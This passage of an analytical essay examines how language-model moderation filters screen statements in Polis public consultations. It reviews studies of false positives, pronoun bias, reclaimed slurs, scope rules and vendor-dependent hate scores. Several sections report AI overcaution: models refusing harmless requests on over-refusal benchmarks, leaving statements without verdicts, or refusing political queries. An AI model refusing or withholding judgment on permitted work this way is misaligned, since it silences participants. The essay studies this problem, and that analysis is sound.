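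Wang and colleagues note that an imagined scenario doesn't show how the model reached its verdict, so they tested the verdicts directly. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 acceptable news comments and counted how many the models then rated as toxic. The neutral introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:" and the others changed the topic and the speaker.

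| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The political introduction raised the false positive rate in every model. The comments were identical, so the introduction must have caused the increase. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attributing the comments to a Republican more than doubled the rate compared with the neutral version. All three models wrongly flagged the comments more often when they were attributed to a Republican than when they were attributed to a Democrat.

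The increases are small in absolute terms, however. Out of 1,000 acceptable comments, the filter wrongly removed three to nine more with the political introduction than with the neutral one. It wrongly removed about fifty more with Llama than with GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues stress that GPT-4 Turbo had stronger political associations than the other models despite making fewer errors, but its verdicts changed least in this experiment. A strong association in the imagined scenarios evidently need not have a large effect on what the filter removes.

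The design also changes both the speaker and the subject of the discussion at once. Models may have learned that politicians insult each other, so replacing "someone" with "a politician" could affect the results whatever the subject. Participants in a public process don't submit statements with a party label attached, though their wording can suggest a political camp. The experiment didn't vary the wording of the comments, so it can't show how a filter would treat a recognisably conservative or progressive proposal.

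### Newer models and the word "you"

All eleven of those models have since been superseded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested two current ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as well as five open models. They used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, though the more expensive tests, including Sonnet's, used only about 60,000 of them. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic, and 7.6 per cent met that threshold. The Claude models received the same question and definitions as the raters.

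Haiku flagged 22 per cent of the comments and Sonnet 27 per cent. In the smaller sample, Haiku caught 65 per cent of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the others. Since toxic comments were rare, these rates imply that a majority of raters considered only about 22 per cent of the comments Haiku flagged to be toxic.

GPT-4o had flagged about 8 per cent of the acceptable comments in Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no test on the same source. The prompts and samples differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that filters have become stricter, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model will remove fewer comments.

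Much of the excess came, unexpectedly, from comments containing "you" or a related word. Haiku flagged 12 per cent of the acceptable comments with no such words and 51 per cent of those with four or more. For a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, the rate rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

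That pair could be a fluke, and comments that say "you" a lot may also be more hostile. Yue and Vance therefore changed the pronouns systematically and had the models judge both versions. Replacing "you" with "they" in clearly acceptable replies deep in a thread lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28 to 20 per cent and Sonnet's from 34 to 22 per cent. Replacing "they" with "you" in other comments deep in a thread raised Haiku's rate from 10 to 15 per cent. The pronoun itself caused part of the over-flagging, but a fair amount remained without it.

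Changing the threshold does not fix this. When Yue and Vance made each model flag only as many comments as the raters had, all seven still flagged acceptable comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Context did not help either. When they showed Haiku the comment that a reply was answering, its errors rose more steeply with the reply's position in the thread. This suggests that giving a filter more context may not fix it, though a previous comment in a quarrel is a different kind of context from the neutral question at the top of a Polis conversation.

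Most of the statements quoted from the 2023 trial refer to the AI in the third person, but people used to typing instructions to a chatbot may well write "You should never lie to me" or "Don't tell me what you think about politics". Haiku did not over-flag "you" in dialogues between people and chatbots, so it might not over-flag these statements either, but nobody seems to have checked. The trial's moderators rewrote the statement on sexual harassment to begin with "The AI should". Rewriting other statements this way would keep the word "you" from causing over-flagging, provided moderators do it before filtering.

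Yue and Vance's experiment did not directly test political views, but it suggests how a filter with no political preference could still flag them disproportionately, because people who feel strongly tend to address their opponents. It also shows that the usual check on a filter, overall agreement with human labels, can miss this kind of bias. When every model flagged the same number of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with the raters but also most distorted the relation between toxicity and a comment's position in the thread.

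### Whether a better policy prompt helps

The obvious remedy for a filter that rejects the wrong statements is to explain the rule more clearly. Chance and Chang tested that remedy on reclaimed slurs, which outsiders use as insults but members of the group use among themselves with pride or affection. Few participants would put a slur in a proposal for an AI constitution, but the case is useful because the right verdict depends on what the author means by the word.

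Chance and Chang compared four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, and by majority about 59 per cent were reclaimed uses. The general models classified each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Where a moderation system only classified posts as harmful or not, the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory".

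The systems agreed poorly with the community, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly every system scored zero or below on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Only two systems were right more often than a program that answered "reclaimed" every time, which would have been right on 59 per cent of the posts. Both did so after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt.

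LlamaGuard's errors closely fit the meaning of over-removal. Its published policy bans content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed use does neither, so a faithful reading of the policy would allow it. LlamaGuard still flagged reclaimed posts at high rates and put them in the same hate category as derogatory ones. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post. However, its developers designed it mainly for conversations between people and language models, so free-standing posts were not a fair test of it.

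The researchers then added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. Results improved for some models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat, an open model. The models' justifications changed more consistently than their verdicts. The models began to repeat words from the explanations, such as "camaraderie", and used the language of reclaimed use even when saying why a post was derogatory.

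ShieldGemma improved most. After Chance and Chang added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of reclaimed posts it recognised, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. On average, the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient overall and no better at telling the two apart. An operator could have had much the same effect by raising the threshold.

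The same could happen if an operator adds "do not reject political opinions merely because they are controversial" to a policy prompt. More political statements would probably get through, along with some abusive ones. That may be a good trade, but accepting more statements wouldn't show that the model had become better at telling controversial statements from abusive ones. The audit's sample of 300 posts is small, and its models are older than the two Claude models that Yue and Vance tested, so a current model might do better.

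Chance and Chang also found that the results depended more on the individual system than on whether its developer had built it for moderation. Whether a contested statement passes the filter can therefore depend more on the choice of vendor than on the stated policy, which makes that choice partly editorial.

### Refusing to process a statement

A language model can also refuse to judge a statement, for instance by replying that it can't discuss the subject. In a Polis conversation with strict moderation, a refused statement stays hidden until a person steps in, as does one flagged as breaching the policy. But depending on how the operator sets up the software, the refused statement could stay in the data file as "unmoderated" and never appear in a count of rejections.

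Yue and Vance's study may show a trace of this. In 198 of the sampled threads, about 1.4 per cent, Sonnet answered at least one comment without choosing any of the permitted options, and the researchers excluded those threads. Nine per cent of the comments in the excluded threads were toxic, compared with 7.5 per cent in the rest of the sample. The gap is small, and the researchers don't say whether the answers were refusals. But missing verdicts do seem to have been slightly more common in the more heated threads, where they would do the most damage to a public process.

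Researchers have built tests for over-refusal, which occurs when a model declines harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) and OR-Bench are early examples, and FalseReject (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is more recent. A model that does badly on such a test reacts to alarming words regardless of their meaning, so an operator has reason to expect it to mishandle blunt statements about crime or religion.

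A good result is less informative, even on a test with political or moral questions. These tests measure whether a model will answer a user, but screening requires it to judge what someone else has written. A model could answer every question about abortion helpfully and still label a participant's statement about abortion as toxic. It could also decline to argue for a view but correctly report that the view breaks no rule. The tests also use requests chosen to look dangerous, so a refusal rate of 10 per cent on them would not mean that the model leaves 10 per cent of ordinary statements without a verdict.

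## How scope filters work, and how well language models apply them

A moderator can exclude a statement as out of scope even if it passes every harm filter, and voters then never see it. To apply a harm filter, a moderator needs little more than the statement and a definition of harm. A scope filter also depends on facts outside the statement, such as what question the organisers asked and what the AI system can do. The organisers or the developer decide most of these facts, so their decisions can exclude a political proposal that nobody has called harmful or even disagreed with.

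### Statements that miss the question

Huang and colleagues report that the website of the 2023 trial asked people for principles for an AI chatbot's behaviour. Proposals about how the police may use AI, or what a company owes workers it replaces with AI, fall outside that request, so a moderator can fairly reject them as irrelevant.

Yet people very much want to say these things about AI. *Polis 2.0*, an undated set of slides by Dale, Narayanan and Megill, summarises a Polis conversation in which over 1,000 Americans discussed AI in general. The topics participants identified as most important were privacy and surveillance, regulation and accountability, deepfakes and misinformation, job displacement, and education. A chatbot's constitution can address some of these, for instance by telling the model not to invent facts about real people, but it can't update legislation "on several fronts",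 as one participant wanted.

The larger opinion group in that conversation had a higher proportion of Democrats and independents and was very interested in regulating AI. The smaller group was more often Republican and a bit more concerned about government overreach. A scope rule that excludes proposals about the law keeps this dispute out of the vote, but it probably disadvantages supporters of regulation more, since they are the ones asking for new laws.

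A rule that excludes demands for public policy is reasonable for a constitution, which can't pass laws. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover public input into organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them. Statements that address the AI but concern society are harder to classify. "AI should not take people's jobs" could be a demand for labour policy, or it could mean that a chatbot should help people with their work instead of offering to do all of it. A moderator who reads it as labour policy will reject it.

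### Rules that the system cannot follow

The moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity," although it fit the trial's question. Huang and colleagues explain that they did so because the model only produced text in a chat window and could not report anything.

The statement is also more political than it looks. Illegal activity includes working without a visa and, in some American states, performing an abortion. Whether an AI should inform on its users is a question about privacy and state power, and people can answer it without knowing what a particular model can do.

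A constitution could still make some use of the statement despite the model's limits. Training compares two responses, so a principle can have an effect whenever they differ in the relevant way. If a user describes thefts at work, one response might suggest going to the police and another might not mention it. A principle favouring the response that most encourages people to report crimes would favour the first. The moderators could have reworded the statement along those lines, as they did with the one on sexual harassment. The new version would have been weaker, and perhaps not what its author wanted, but participants could have voted on it.

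The moderators did accept at least one rule that seems to ask for action. The public constitution includes a principle, inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, against a response that would "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". A chatbot can't call an ambulance any more than it can call the police, so the principle makes sense only as a preference between two responses. A principle about reporting crimes would have made sense in the same way.

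A literal feasibility rule also favours prohibitions over demands. Suppose another participant had written "The AI should never report its users to the police". A chatbot that can't contact the police complies automatically, so a moderator has no reason to call the statement infeasible. Only the people who want the AI to stay out of law enforcement would then have their position put to a vote. Their opponents could vote against the ban, but they couldn't vote for a duty to report. Huang and colleagues don't mention such a statement, so this is an objection to the rule and not a finding about the trial.

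Feasibility also changes with time. A language model with access to an email account can write to a regulator, and developers now commonly give models such tools. For those systems, it would be useful to know what 1,002 Americans thought about reporting crimes in 2023, but the trial's published results don't show this. A vote on such a general statement would still have left open which crimes to report, on what evidence and to whom. The team's other example, a statement that the AI should keep up with current events, has also become more feasible now that chatbots can search the web, but it mattered much less politically.

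### Product features that express values

The criteria in Anthropic's post also excluded statements about what the product can do rather than what the AI should value. The two are hard to separate because users often encounter a company's values through its features. For example, "Parents should be able to read their children's conversations with the AI" describes a feature, but it also takes a position on how much privacy a teenager should have. A proposal that the AI should forget everything a user tells it also combines a feature with a value judgment.

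A moderator can object to almost any proposal about access, price or stored data as out of scope. Applied strictly, the scope rule lets the public vote on how the AI talks but not on how the developer runs the service. The rule has a practical basis, since a constitution can't change how a company stores data, but the proposals the rule removes are often the ones that would require the company to give something up.

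One principle that passed moderation favours the response that is most "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". A stricter moderator might have rejected it as a request for a product feature. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain why the resulting model's bias fell more for disability than for other characteristics in a test of social stereotypes. If they are right, a statement that could be read as a feature request changed how the model treats people.

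### Several ideas in one statement

The rule against double statements works against people whose opinions have conditions or exceptions. For example, a moderator could reject the invented statement "The AI should keep what users tell it private unless a child is in danger" for containing two ideas, or split it into one statement about privacy and another about protecting children. Voters would probably approve both, and the constitution would contain two principles that conflict in the case the author had in mind.

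Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model. A strict rule against statements with multiple ideas makes that problem worse, because a participant usually needs two clauses to say which principle should take priority.

People apply the one-idea rule loosely. In the conversation that Dale and colleagues summarise, one participant wrote that AI can serve as supplemental learning material, and added in a second sentence that children must first learn how to think about what they see. The slides list this among the views that both opinion groups shared, but a program that counted ideas literally would have removed it. It might also have rejected one of the 2023 trial's own seed statements, that the AI should not say "racist or sexist things", because racism and sexism are two subjects.

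### Claims of fact that are hard to verify

Some organisers also restrict factual claims. The University of Melbourne rejects comments with claims that moderators can't easily verify, and asks participants to express views based on their "values and experiences" instead. Its moderators may also edit a comment to remove the unverified claim and keep the sentiment.

The rule has a good purpose. A Polis conversation shows participants' statements to many other people, and votes on a factual claim measure how many people believe it, which is not what the organizers of a consultation usually want to know. A moderator would have good reason not to show a proposal that an AI should warn parents that vaccines cause autism.

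But political proposals often rest on disputed facts. For example, researchers disagree about the claim in "AI should warn parents that social media harms teenagers". How easily a moderator can verify a claim also depends on who has already investigated it. A moderator can check a government statistic in a minute, but may be unable to confirm a true allegation that a company hides complaints. The rule therefore tends to favour people whose views rest on official sources, even if the moderator has no such preference.

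Editing avoids some of these removals but changes what people vote on. Suppose a participant writes "AI should not screen job applicants because it discriminates against older people", and the moderator keeps only the part before "because". Voters who would have agreed for that reason may not think of it, and voters who doubt the reason can no longer object to it.

Some statements make a factual claim but no proposal. In the conversation on *Polis 2.0*, both groups also supported the statement "Deepfakes are making it harder to believe what we see online." A moderator who followed the Melbourne rule strictly would remove the claim and have nothing left.

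### A language model against human moderators

In June 2023, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues) discussed moderation as a possible use of language models. Anthropic published its post on the trial four months later. Two of the paper's co-authors at Anthropic, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, also worked on the trial, which still used human moderators.

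The most direct evidence on how well a language model screens statements comes from *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024). The study used 1,648 statements from five Polis conversations that people had already moderated. One conversation was about local issues in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the other four were held in New Zealand, on biodiversity, fresh water, taxes and affordable housing. The researchers gave Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, instructions based on the Computational Democracy Project's guidelines, had it judge each statement separately, and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators.

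They tested eight set-ups, one for every combination of three choices:

- The model had three labels (accept, unsure, reject) or seven, with separate labels for grounds such as spam, irrelevance, scope and complexity.
- It answered at once or wrote down its reasoning before deciding.
- It judged the statement directly or first extracted the problem, the proposed solution and the number of ideas. In the extraction set-ups, a statement had to name at least one problem or solution and contain no more than one idea.

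Bhatia and Sukthankar tried to keep the model lenient, because voters can still reject a bad statement that it lets through but will probably never see a good one that it removes. In one sentence they write that they prefer false positives to false negatives, which would mean a strict filter, but judging by the surrounding argument, they almost certainly swapped the terms.

Their main measure was the F1 score. With $TP$ for statements that both the model and the humans rejected, $FP$ for those that only the model rejected and $FN$ for those that only the humans rejected,

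$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The score is 1 if the model rejects exactly the statements the humans rejected, and 0 if the two sets share no statements. The averages in the table give larger conversations more weight.

| Set-up | Average F1 | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 0.24 | 6% | 10% |
| Three labels, reasoning | 0.19 | 8% | 20% |
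| Three labels, extraction | 0.15 | 5% | 16% |
| Three labels, both | 0.20 | 6% | 27% |
| Seven labels | 0.08 | 2% | 4% |
| Seven labels, reasoning | 0.18 | 4% | 5% |
| Seven labels, extraction | 0.14 | 3% | 13% |
| Seven labels, both | 0.13 | 3% | 9% |

The simplest set-up agreed best with the human moderators, but still poorly. With it, Mixtral had an F1 score of 0.26 on the Bowling Green conversation, while a program that rejected every statement would have scored 0.49. No one would want a filter that rejects everything, so the comparison partly shows a flaw in the F1 score, which ignores statements that both the filter and the moderators accept.

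Bhatia and Sukthankar conclude that the model is not reliable enough to replace human moderators but is suited to working alongside them, because its false positive rate is low. They add that Kolla and colleagues had similar results on Reddit, where GPT-3.5 sometimes reversed its decision when asked again.

### What the low rate means in Bowling Green

The Bowling Green data allow a rough calculation of how many of the model's rejections were wrong. The conversation took place in 2018, and about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents took part, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. Human moderators accepted 607 statements and rejected 289. With the simplest set-up, Mixtral had a false positive rate of 0.06, so it rejected about 36 of the 607 accepted statements. If $x$ is the number that both the model and the humans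 rejected, the F1 score gives

$$0.26 = \frac{2x}{2x + 36 + (289 - x)} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x \approx 49$$

The model therefore rejected about 85 statements, of which human moderators had accepted 36, or 42 per cent. Bhatia and Sukthankar don't publish these counts, which are calculated from rounded figures and exclude the roughly 1 per cent of statements on which the model was unsure. With rounding alone, the share could be anywhere from 40 to 45 per cent.

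If the model had picked 85 statements at random, about 27 of them would have been ones the human moderators rejected. It did better than that, so its instructions helped, but an organiser who let it decide alone would have lost nearly three acceptable statements for every four that the moderators also rejected.

The same calculation for other set-ups shows what the organiser could gain by making the model more cautious.

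| Set-up, Bowling Green | Both reject | Only the model rejects | Only the humans reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 49 | 36 | 240 |
| Three labels, both techniques | 30 | 12 | 259 |
| Seven labels | 13 | 12 | 276 |
| Seven labels, extraction | 17 | 6 | 272 |

The smaller counts are rougher, because rounding affects them more. With three labels and both techniques, the model wrongly rejected a third as many statements as in the simplest set-up and still caught 30 of those that the humans had removed. A trial run on one conversation is evidently a poor guide to the next. An organiser in Kentucky might well have chosen this set-up, but in the New Zealand conversation on fresh water it had the worst result in the study, rejecting 27 per cent of the acceptable statements.

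In all four set-ups, the model let through more than 80 per cent of the statements that humans had removed. Many of these were probably duplicates. The model received one statement at a time, so it could not detect that someone had already made the same point. When the researchers included the earlier statements, the input often exceeded the model's limits or the computer's memory. Current models accept far longer inputs, so a new test might show much better results on duplicates. Longer inputs would not help with the 36 acceptable statements, which the model rejected for some other reason.

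### Why agreement with moderators is not enough

Some of those 36 rejections may have been right. The test counts a rejection as a mistake whenever the human moderators accepted the statement, but the moderators could have overlooked an irrelevant or muddled one. More importantly, if a moderator had removed every statement critical of the local government, a model that did the same would have had a perfect score.

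The human decisions also came from different organisations, which may have applied different rules. The American Assembly facilitated the conversation in Bowling Green, and Public Engagement Projects ran those in New Zealand with the news outlet Scoop. Bhatia and Sukthankar gave the model the same general guidelines for all five conversations, so some of the variation between them may be due to the moderators rather than the model.

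Bowling Green would be a good place to look for political bias, because the summary of *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* mentions statements on divisive issues such as immigration and LGBTQ rights. But Bhatia and Sukthankar don't break down the errors by subject, so it is unknown whether any of the 36 were about these issues. According to the same summary, participants submitted "over 600 statements", which fits the 607 that the moderators accepted better than the 896 in the data. The summary doesn't mention that the moderators removed almost a third of the statements.

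Better models may apply a scope filter's rules more accurately, but that won't fix a problem with the rules themselves. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) expect problems such as bias and weak performance in languages other than English to become negligible as models improve. They therefore study how turning a community's moderation policy into a prompt affects its self-governance. If a scope filter's prompt excludes infeasible proposals, a model that follows it perfectly will still remove the statement about reporting crimes.

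### A newer test on Reddit

Mixtral is an old model, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. *The Gray Area* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, on decisions by Reddit moderators. Each model received a comment, along with the name, description and rules of the community, and had to predict whether the moderators had approved or removed the comment. This task is closer to scope filtering than a toxicity test is, because Reddit communities have their own rules about what belongs there.

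The researchers tried eleven versions of the prompt on the four open models and found that the wording mattered less for larger models. That is encouraging, given how much Mixtral's results varied between set-ups, but the finding covers only the prompt's format and wording, not the choice of rules. They also used macro-F1, which averages the scores for approvals and removals, so a program that removed everything could not score well.

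*The Gray Area* separates disputed cases from undisputed ones, and human moderators' decisions from those of bots, which is the most useful part of its design for a public consultation. A model might recognise spam reliably but fail on the statements that moderators disagree about, and its average score would still look good because spam is common. Contentious political proposals are likely to be among the disputed cases, so an organiser should want to know the model's score on those cases. Bbot decisions are worth separating because agreement with them shows only that the model can imitate another program.

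### Who moderated later consultations

Bowling Green held a much larger Polis conversation, What Could BG Be?, from 14 February to 17 March 2025 to collect ideas for a 25-year plan. According to Polygraph's official report on the results, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) says residents used machine learning to shape civic debate, which could give the impression that software decided which statements people saw.

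The documented use of AI came after the conversation had closed. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, Google's Gemini models then sorted the statements into topics and summarised them. The guide doesn't specify who or what had screened the statements before the vote. For advice on keeping out bad actors, it refers organisers to their platform provider. Polygraph credits Innovation Engine (a local strategy firm), Jigsaw and the Computational Democracy Project with the consultation, but doesn't mention moderation.

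The only figures come from the local newspaper. In early March, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that about 5,500 statements had been submitted and nearly 3,500 remained after moderation "primarily for redundancy". He doesn't identify the moderators either. Residents had submitted about 1,500 statements in the previous week. Reading those would take about 12 hours at half a minute each, so a few people could have moderated them without software, though this doesn't show that they did.

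Removing duplicates is the least political reason for moderation, and at least one contested subject got through. Horowitz lists a local Fairness Ordinance, a law against discrimination on grounds such as sexual orientation, among the common topics. But if the roughly 2,000 removals were only "primarily" duplicates, some could have been made for other reasons, and even a tenth would be 200 statements.

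In the conversation about AI that Dale and colleagues summarise, the organisers kept about 1,000 of the participants' statements, and "human moderation" removed 300 others. The slides don't give the criteria for removal. The conversation collected opinions on AI in general and did not produce a constitution, but it is similar enough to the 2023 trial to compare how much moderation removed from each.

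| Conversation | Submitted | Removed | Share removed | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green, 2018 | 896 | 289 | 32% | People |
| New Zealand, four conversations | 752 | 294 | 39% | People |
| Bowling Green, 2025 (early March) | about 5,500 | about 2,000 | 36% | Not stated |
| Americans' views on AI, undated | about 1,300 | about 300 | 23% | People |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,127 | 852 | 76% | People |

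The 2023 trial removed about twice the share of statements that any other conversation in the table did. Its subject can't fully explain this, because Dale and colleagues also asked a sample of the American public about AI. But the trial asked a narrower question, and its moderators had to reject proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect. They may also have been stricter about duplicates, and the published totals don't distinguish duplicates from statements removed as out of scope.

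## How the choice of filter becomes an editorial choice

An organiser who replaces human moderators with software still makes most of the decisions the moderators would have made, but makes them in advance and for every statement at once. For example, a participant might submit the proposal "AI should refuse to help people who are in the country illegally". It is contentious but contains no insult, and a chatbot could follow it whenever a user mentions their immigration status. At least six of the software's settings affect whether voters see it.

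| Setting | A choice that makes admission likelier | A choice that makes removal likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its score depends mostly on what the sentence proposes | Its score depends mostly on which group the sentence names |
| Policy prompt | "Reject hateful statements" | "Reject hateful or offensive statements" |
| Categories | Hate and threats | Hate, threats and discrimination |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.4 |
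| Uncertain cases | Voters see them | They stay hidden until someone reads them |
| Reviewer | Looks for wrongful removals | Looks for anything that could upset participants |

An organiser could defend every choice in the table, and none is specifically about immigration. But the opposite proposal, that AI should help everyone regardless of immigration status, would probably pass the filter whichever choice the organiser made. With the stricter settings, voters might see only one side of the dispute.

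### Seven systems, the same sentences

The effect of choosing one model over another is best documented for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built the main set of 958,500 by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society" and, in most cases, a call to action. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so the rest of the wording can't explain differences in results between groups. Smaller sets contained praise and neutral remarks.

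Three of the systems were moderation services, from OpenAI, the French company Mistral, and Google (Perspective API). The other four were general language models, which received a short prompt asking for a rating and a verdict. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that six of the seven systems assigned to hostile sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
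|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest scores of the six to attacks on "woke people" and the second highest to attacks on Christians. An organiser therefore can't simply pick a strict or a lenient filter, because which filters are stricter depends on the group being attacked. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

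These gaps don't translate directly into removals. One system's score measures confidence and another's measures severity, so 0.5 need not mean the same thing in both. Most of the sentences were plainly hateful, so a high score was correct. But because the design paired every group with every phrase, it also produced sentences such as "Some rich people don't work hard enough", which few people would call hate speech, so some of the low scores were probably correct too. The models are also old by now.

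The sentences of praise test over-removal more directly. Most systems gave praise without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective API averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, whereas OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. Praise of "alt-right members" scored 0.96 with Mistral's service and zero with GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's and Google's systems rely heavily on which group is mentioned, while OpenAI's service relies more on the language used about it.

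An organiser might well want to reject "All KKK members are great people", but a filter that relies on group names can also reject proposals for equal treatment, which have to name a group.

Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. The prompts varied in length, definition of hate speech and answer format. Each model's verdicts stayed nearly the same across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another.

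That seems to conflict with other work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, warns that replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering punctuation can significantly change a model's output. *Case as Judge* (2026) also warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can reverse decisions on the same content. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because all ten prompts asked about hate speech and most of the test sentences were blatant. A rule against "offensive" or "irrelevant" statements leaves more room for interpretation, and contentious proposals seldom break such a rule blatantly.

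### From a score to a decision

Companies document their thresholds poorly, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred them from the results. Mistral's service flagged text that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's threshold appeared to be 0.40. A statement that scored 0.5 on both would pass Mistral's service but be flagged by OpenAI's. An organiser who relies on a vendor's yes-or-no result also adopts its threshold, perhaps without knowing what it is.

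The general language models had no fixed cut-off. When asked for both a rating and a verdict, Mistral Large tended to switch from "safe" to "flag" at a rating of about 0.4 for sentences about Christians or "woke people", and at about 0.5 for sentences about Asians. The same middling rating was therefore more likely to lead to a flag for some groups than for others.

Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce such differences. The organiser then has to decide how many of them must flag a statement before the software removes it. Suppose three filters each wrongly flag 5 per cent of acceptable statements, and their errors are independent. Removing everything that any filter flags would remove 14 per cent of the acceptable statements. Requiring two flags would remove less than 1 per cent, and requiring all three would remove almost none, but more abuse would get through.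 Real filters probably share many of their mistakes, so the differences between these rules would be smaller.

A filter may return no verdict on some statements. Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences that contained slurs. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), a DeepSeek model refused 47 per cent of 1,360 queries about political censorship in China, and GPT-4o-mini refused 41 per cent. The DeepSeek model refused more of the queries about political parties, leaders and human rights, while GPT-4o-mini refused more of those about religious freedom and forced organ harvesting. Answering a query is a different task from screening a statement, but if a filter also refused some subjects more than others, the choice of model would affect which subjects lacked verdicts, and the organiser's rule for missing verdicts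 would determine whether those statements were kept.

A human reviewer can restore a wrongly rejected statement only if the software passes it on. If the organiser sends the reviewer only the uncertain cases, statements that the filter wrongly rejects with high confidence stay excluded. The reviewer's employer also matters, because a member of the developer's staff would be judging which demands on the developer the public may vote on.

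### Filters with an assigned ideology

A policy prompt can also give the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how much difference this makes. They had each model take the Political Compass Test using 200,000 machine-written personas. The test's 62 questions place a respondent on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers picked 100 extreme personas from each corner of the map and had the model classify texts as each of them.

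On 10,000 texts about groups such as Muslims, women and white people, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, was right 80.8 per cent of the time without a persona and 81.3 per cent with one, on average. What changed was how readily the models flagged a text. The published figures also allow an estimate of the false positive rate. If $d$ is the share of texts flagged, $p$ the precision and $r$ the share of hateful texts caught,

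$$\text{share hateful} = \frac{d\,p}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{d\,(1-p)}{1 - d\,p/r}$$

| Model | Flagged, right-authoritarian personas | Flagged, left-libertarian personas | Estimated false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 18% and 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1% | 32.5% | 17% and 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 20% and 24% |

With the largest model, switching from right-authoritarian to left-libertarian personas would make the filter reject about 40 more of every 1,000 acceptable texts. An organiser who monitored only accuracy would not notice, because the left-libertarian personas also caught more hateful texts.

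Civelli and colleagues then compared how 200 personas from the far economic left and 200 from the far right judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Human annotators had labelled all the posts hateful. The table shows the share of posts each set flagged, with the left-wing personas first.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
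| Democrats | 55% / 42% | 50% / 44% | 65% / 49% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |
| Conservatives | 56% / 42% | 43% / 51% | 54% / 62% |

The small model flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the post attacked. The two larger models flagged attacks on a political side more often when given a persona from that side than when given an opposing one. Model size may explain the difference, since the small and large Llama differ in this way, but three models from two families are a small sample.

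All of these posts were supposed to be flagged, so a higher rate means the model missed fewer of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a right-wing persona would also remove fair criticism of Republicans, though that seems a reasonable worry.

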